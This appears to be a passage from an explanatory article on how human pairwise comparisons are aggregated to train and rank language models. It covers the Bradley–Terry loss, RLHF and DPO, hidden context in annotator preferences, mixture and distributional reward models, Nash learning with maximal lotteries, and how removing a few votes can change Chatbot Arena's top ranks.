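Agreement was low throughout, partly because Song and colleagues had chosen translation systems of similar quality. Asking people simply to choose the better translation barely improved agreement, but it reduced the estimated cost by about a third. People also marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations together. When the same error appeared in both Chinese-to-English translations, they marked the same words 68% of the time, compared with 27% when they saw the translations separately.

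Comparisons save less time when most of the work is reading, because the judge must read two items. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed more when comparing captions than when rating them, but were not clearly faster.

One method of asking can produce reliable answers that differ from those another method would produce. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road safety program that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same programs with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. People seem to give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose, and agreement among them doesn't show that this weight is right.

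Neither Yang and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested full rankings, so the case for them rests mostly on the number of comparisons they require. A consistent judge can sort ten items with as few as 22 two-way comparisons instead of all 45. A ranking made in one sitting also applies a single standard to all the items. But it forces the judge to separate items that seem equal, and, like a pairwise choice, it doesn't show whether the top item is acceptable. For pairwise studies, Chen and colleagues recommend asking separately, for each pair, which answer is better and whether each is good enough.

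## Human preference data used to train and rank language models

People's comparisons of chatbot answers serve mainly to train language models and to rank finished ones on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena. Both uses are forms of rank aggregation because they combine many people's judgments into one set of scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry model.

### From comparisons to a reward

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes three stages in the standard training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate good example answers. They then ask annotators to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on these choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

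A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31. The sum of the losses is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so minimizing it is the same maximum likelihood estimation that produces a leaderboard. But a reward model calculates each score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

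In the last stage, developers train the model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original language model. The optimal model gives each answer its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by e², or about 7.4, so the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order.

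InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is an early example of a language model trained on human rankings. Annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers split every ranking into pairs to train the reward model. An annotator who ranked four answers to one prompt therefore supplied six comparisons.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This works because rewards determine the trained model's probabilities, so the differences between rewards can be calculated from those probabilities. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood, so it combines people's judgments in much the same way as reward-model training does. Kahneman–Tversky optimization replaces comparisons with a "good" or "bad" label for each answer. Generative reward models write a critique before giving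 a verdict. Among reward models that output a single number, the Bradley–Terry loss is still common, according to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026).

### Why Bradley–Terry gives the Borda order

As noted earlier, the fitted win totals in a Bradley–Terry model match the observed ones. Suppose annotators compare every pair of items equally often, and let p_ij be the share who prefer item i to item j. For an item i with score u_i, the match means that

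sum over j of p_ij = sum over j of 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

The left side is the item's Borda count divided by the number of judges. The right side is larger for items with higher scores, because if A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every third item and more than a 50% chance against B. A therefore also has the higher Borda count. The same argument applies with A and B swapped, so ranking by score and ranking by Borda count always give the same order.

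For the nine judges in the first section, the fitted scores are 0.46 for B, −0.15 for A and −0.31 for C.

| Pair | Judges' choices | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 56% | 65% |
| B over C | 78% | 68% |
| A over C | 44% | 54% |

The model puts A above C, although five of the nine judges prefer C. A gets four votes against B while C gets only two, and this difference outweighs C's one-vote majority over A. Training a language model on these scores would favor A over C, and collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

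Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this result for reward learning in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the answer with the highest reward is the Borda winner.

### The effect of which pairs people compare

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparison data gives the Bradley–Terry model closest to the actual preference rates, even if the model is not correct. The distance for each pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, and outside a planned experiment some pairs appear far more often than others.

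The order can therefore depend on the researcher's choice of pairs, even when the judges' preferences stay the same. If the nine judges compare A with C twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the fitted scores of A and C are equal. If they compare A with C more often than that, C moves ahead.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimated how common this problem might be from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer option, then calculated the Borda order under different sampling rates. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared could change the order, and for 136 it could change the top option. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the probability away from equal sampling was enough. The respondents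 did not make pairwise comparisons, so these figures depend on the model the researchers used to infer those comparisons.

If the data follow a Bradley–Terry model, uneven sampling affects only the precision of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues identify one way to guarantee that the data follow the model. For each prompt, a developer draws the winning answer from one source and, independently, the losing answer from another. The correct score for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the first source to its probability in the second. An answer that makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers has a score of ln 3, or about 1.1. A good fit to such data reflects how the developer built the pairs and is not evidence that people's preferences follow the model.

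### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity, their circumstances, the instructions they followed and momentary noise, so it covers both differing preferences and errors.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value this information at −1 and the other 20% value it at 10. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the information does more good than harm. But 80% of the comparisons favor responses without it, so the reward model learns to score those responses higher.

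Changing the aggregation method can't solve this problem. If the low-income students valued the information at 2, the average would be −0.4, but every vote would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the proof to annotators who choose with Bradley–Terry noise, where people with stronger preferences do answer more consistently. Shirali and colleagues then extended it to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer changes continuously with the difference in value.

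If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, Bradley–Terry orders the answers by their average value, except under some unusual noise distributions. This is the equal-noise assumption of the older models, and it fails in the earlier sea urchin example. Sea urchin is divisive but has the highest mean, and it beats the fresh and stale cucumber rolls by majorities of 57% and 63%. Bradley–Terry still puts the fresh roll first, because the fresh roll beats the stale one almost every time, which brings the sum of its two win rates to 1.43, compared with 1.20 for sea urchin.

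### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that researchers cannot, in general, sort annotators into types and give each type its own rewards if each person makes only one choice between two responses, even with infinitely many annotators.

Their proof uses a population in which half the people have the opposite tastes to the other half. For example, half might value length in a summary and the other half value brevity equally strongly. Votes between any two summaries then split evenly, as they would if everyone tossed a coin, however strong the tastes are. Choices among three summaries do depend on how strong the tastes are. In the table, a summary's reward is the person's taste for length multiplied by −1 for a short summary, 0 for a medium one and 1 for a long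 one.

| Tastes for length | Every pair | Short chosen from three | Medium chosen from three | Long chosen from three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 for half, −1 for half | 50% | 37.8% | 24.5% | 37.8% |
| 2 for half, −2 for half | 50% | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |

Few people choose the medium summary when tastes are strong, because it is nobody's favorite. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem that Jeremy Fox and colleagues published in 2012 for choices like these. One choice per person, from an unlimited number of people, determines the whole distribution of tastes under the following conditions:

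- Each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to e raised to its reward.
- If m_k is the average of the k-th power of the size of people's weights, every m_k is finite and the sum of m_k^(−1/k) over all k is infinite. This is Carleman's condition, which normal, uniform and exponential distributions satisfy.
- The features of the answers vary in every direction around zero.
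- The prompts and answers that a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
- Each person chooses from at least three answers.

The favorite of the three is enough, so a full ranking isn't necessary. Nobody has yet extended this result beyond reward models that add up a short list of known features.

Two-way choices can also work if each person makes many of them. The comparisons must differ in as many independent ways as there are features, and the researcher must know the person's choice probability for each comparison. This might be feasible with a handful of features, but a realistic reward model would require an enormous number of answers from every annotator.

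Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people, each of whom had one of three personalities and made one choice. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. The researchers fitted a mixture of language models to either two-way or three-way choices, then measured how often the best model for each personality predicted that group's preferences.

| Personality | Two-way choices | Three-way choices | True types known |
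|---|---|---|---|
| First | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Opposite of the first | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped the two opposed groups, as the theory predicts, but the results were still far below those obtained when the types were known. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many people are enough in practice.

InstructGPT's rankings contained this kind of information, but splitting them into pairs discards it unless the researcher records which pairs came from the same ranking.

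Asking the same annotator again provides a different kind of information. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that an even split can have three causes. People may hold opposite preferences, which is a reason to personalize answers. Each person may waver, which is a reason to average. Or nobody may have a preference and the form may force them to choose, which is a reason to ask a different question or let the system abstain. Anonymous two-way votes can't distinguish between these causes.

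If 70% of votes favor response A over response B, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Asking each annotator twice shows how much of this disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. All of it does if annotators never contradict themselves, and none does if they contradict themselves 42% of the time. If they contradict themselves 30% of the time, lasting differences account for the other 12 points, or 29% of the disagreement (12/42). Offering a "no preference" button then shows how much of the rest comes from people without a preference.

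This calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their preference is fixed. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Saravanan and colleagues checked their formulas only on simulated data, but the method adds little work because a researcher needs to repeat only a small share of the questions.

### Several rewards, or a range of rewards

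Chidambaram and colleagues fit a mixture of the kind described earlier, with a separate language model for each type of annotator. They estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, retrain each model with those probabilities as weights, and repeat. They then combine the models into one by minimizing the largest loss to any type of annotator, compared with that type having its own model.

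They simulated annotators from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Compared with ordinary DPO, the mixture improved accuracy by 2.9 percentage points for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, but lowered it by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico. These differences are small, given that the mixture requires training several models. The result also depends on the program's starting point and on the number of types, which the researcher must choose.

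Siththaranjan and colleagues instead give each answer a range of possible rewards. One version is the Normal RUM, except that the reward model calculates each answer's mean and variance from the text. A second version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced rewards.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, a public data set in which annotators judged about half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one.

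| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several rewards | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several rewards, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

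The cautious versions score an answer by the 1st percentile of its range instead of the mean. A harmful but helpful answer does well by one standard and badly by the other, so it has a wide range and a poor 1st percentile. When scored by the mean, both new models preferred harmful answers more often than Bradley–Terry did. The benefit comes from using the spread, so a developer has to decide that disagreement should count against an answer. That makes sense for safety, but the same rule would penalize a poem that some people love and others dislike. The experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

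The spread revealed the mixed standards without labels. In the first version, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in reward after training on helpfulness alone, 77% after training on harmlessness alone, and 53% after training on both.

The 2026 paper on ordinal rewards extends the second version by assigning a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. If A is certain to get a 5, and B gets a 2 or an 8 with equal probability, A wins half the time. B's ratings have two peaks, which a normal distribution can't represent.

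Shirali and colleagues considered a third option, training on the average reward across types. They proved that DPO-style training can do this if representatives of every type judge every pair and follow the Bradley–Terry model. With more than three types, however, any such method must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids this waste, but the developer has to know the types and pay to train all the models.

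### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which, unlike all the methods above, does not assign rewards to answers. It starts from a model of the probability that a person prefers one answer to another, and this model can represent cyclic preferences. The aim is to find a language model whose answers people prefer as often as possible when the competing answers come from the rival that is hardest for it to beat. In game theory, this is a Nash equilibrium of a contest between two language models.

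Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues showed in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s. A maximal lottery gives each item a probability of being chosen, such that no other set of probabilities beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If one item beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1, so for the nine judges the lottery always picks B. In Condorcet's three-judge cycle, each item gets a probability of one third.

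When the majorities in a three-item cycle differ in size, the lottery picks each item with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In Young's example with 60 voters, a beats b by 6 votes, b beats c by 24 and c beats a by 10, so the lottery picks a with probability 24/40 = 60%, b with 25% and c with 15%. But the Kemeny ranking for these votes is b > c > a. A lottery can be a reasonable compromise among people who want different things, but if the voters are trying to find a true order, it makes no sense to give a 60% chance to the item that the most likely ranking puts last.

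Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method with simulated voters and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They used only one prompt, a request for a favorite color, and each data set had 2,048 comparisons. They trained one copy of the model with ordinary RLHF and another with a form of Nash learning.

| Simulated voters | RLHF's answer | Nash learning's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 red > green > blue, 3 blue > red > green | Red nearly always | Blue nearly always |
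| The same voters without green | Blue nearly always | Blue nearly always |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | One color (green in this run) | Each color about a third of the time |

The first row follows from the Borda counts, which are 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Adding green, which nobody puts first, changes RLHF's answer from blue to red. It also gives the three voters who prefer blue a reason to lie. If they falsely put red last, red's count falls to 4 and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence reward models in the same way.

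These tests confirm that training can reach the outcomes the theory predicts when there are three one-word answers. They don't show that Nash learning gives better answers to ordinary questions, where the possible answers are practically unlimited and the preference model has to predict how people would compare most of them. A maximal lottery also ignores how strongly people feel. With two options and a 51% majority, it always picks the majority's choice, and it would leave out the Pell Grant information, as Bradley–Terry does.

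| Method | Extra information needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of types | Several choices per annotator, or choices among three | One language model per type |
| Range of rewards | None | A decision about how to treat spread |
| Average of types' rewards | Each annotator's type | One reward model per type |
| Nash learning | None | A model that compares pairs, and no account of strength |

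### The case for keeping Bradley–Terry

A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, each with its own win rate, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only 99 free scores to predict all these rates, so each comparison also helps to place answers it didn't include. Pukdee and colleagues found that the model learns fastest when the gaps between answers are large and the comparisons link all the answers well. Developers can influence both when they choose which pairs to show.

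The resulting order is often right even when people disagree. Shirali and colleagues relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length exchanges, and picked one type at random for each comparison. An ordinary reward model still ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward. When the researchers repeated each comparison until all three types agreed, the figure rose to 93.9%. DPO scored 67.4% and 71.7% on the same two data sets, so the choice between a reward model and DPO mattered much more than accounting for annotator types. However, real differences in values may not be as easy to learn from text as length preferences.

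Better-fitting models don't always predict better. On the Arena votes, allowing for near-copies hardly changed the leaderboard. The rating-distribution model from 2026 averaged 74.2 over four tests, compared with 68.6 for a Bradley–Terry reward model of similar size. But on one of the four, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored 68.3 and no version of the new model exceeded 65.3. The two also started from different language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

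The case is weaker for the sizes of the gaps, which also affect training, because a vote counts the same whether the annotator cares a little or a lot. *The Sign Estimator* reports that the standard fit can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. This matters less for a leaderboard, where the order is the main result.

### How few votes can change the top of a leaderboard

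Even the order of two models can be fragile when they are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Refitting confirmed every change they report, but removing a smaller set of votes might have the same effect.

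| Data | Judges | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

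On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five. In each of the two votes that changed first place, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote affects a score in proportion to how surprising it is. A loss with a predicted probability of 10% pulls the score down by 0.9 units, while a loss to an equal opponent pulls it down by 0.5.

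This sensitivity arises whenever the top two are nearly equal, and the basketball result shows that it isn't peculiar to human judgments. If one model leads another by 501 votes to 499, removing three of its wins puts it behind. But the standard error of that count is about 16 votes, so sampling error alone makes the order uncertain. Huang and colleagues also chose the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The data come from the GPT-4 period, so the numbers don't describe today's leaderboard.

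Confidence intervals only partly solve the problem. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, which it computes by repeatedly resampling the votes, and models can share a rank. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where this method put one model alone in first place, but no longer did after they removed a small share of the votes.

MT-bench was much more stable. It uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, which may produce clearer verdicts. It also includes only six models, so the top two may have been further apart. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't distinguish between models, and sending specialist questions to people who can judge the answers.
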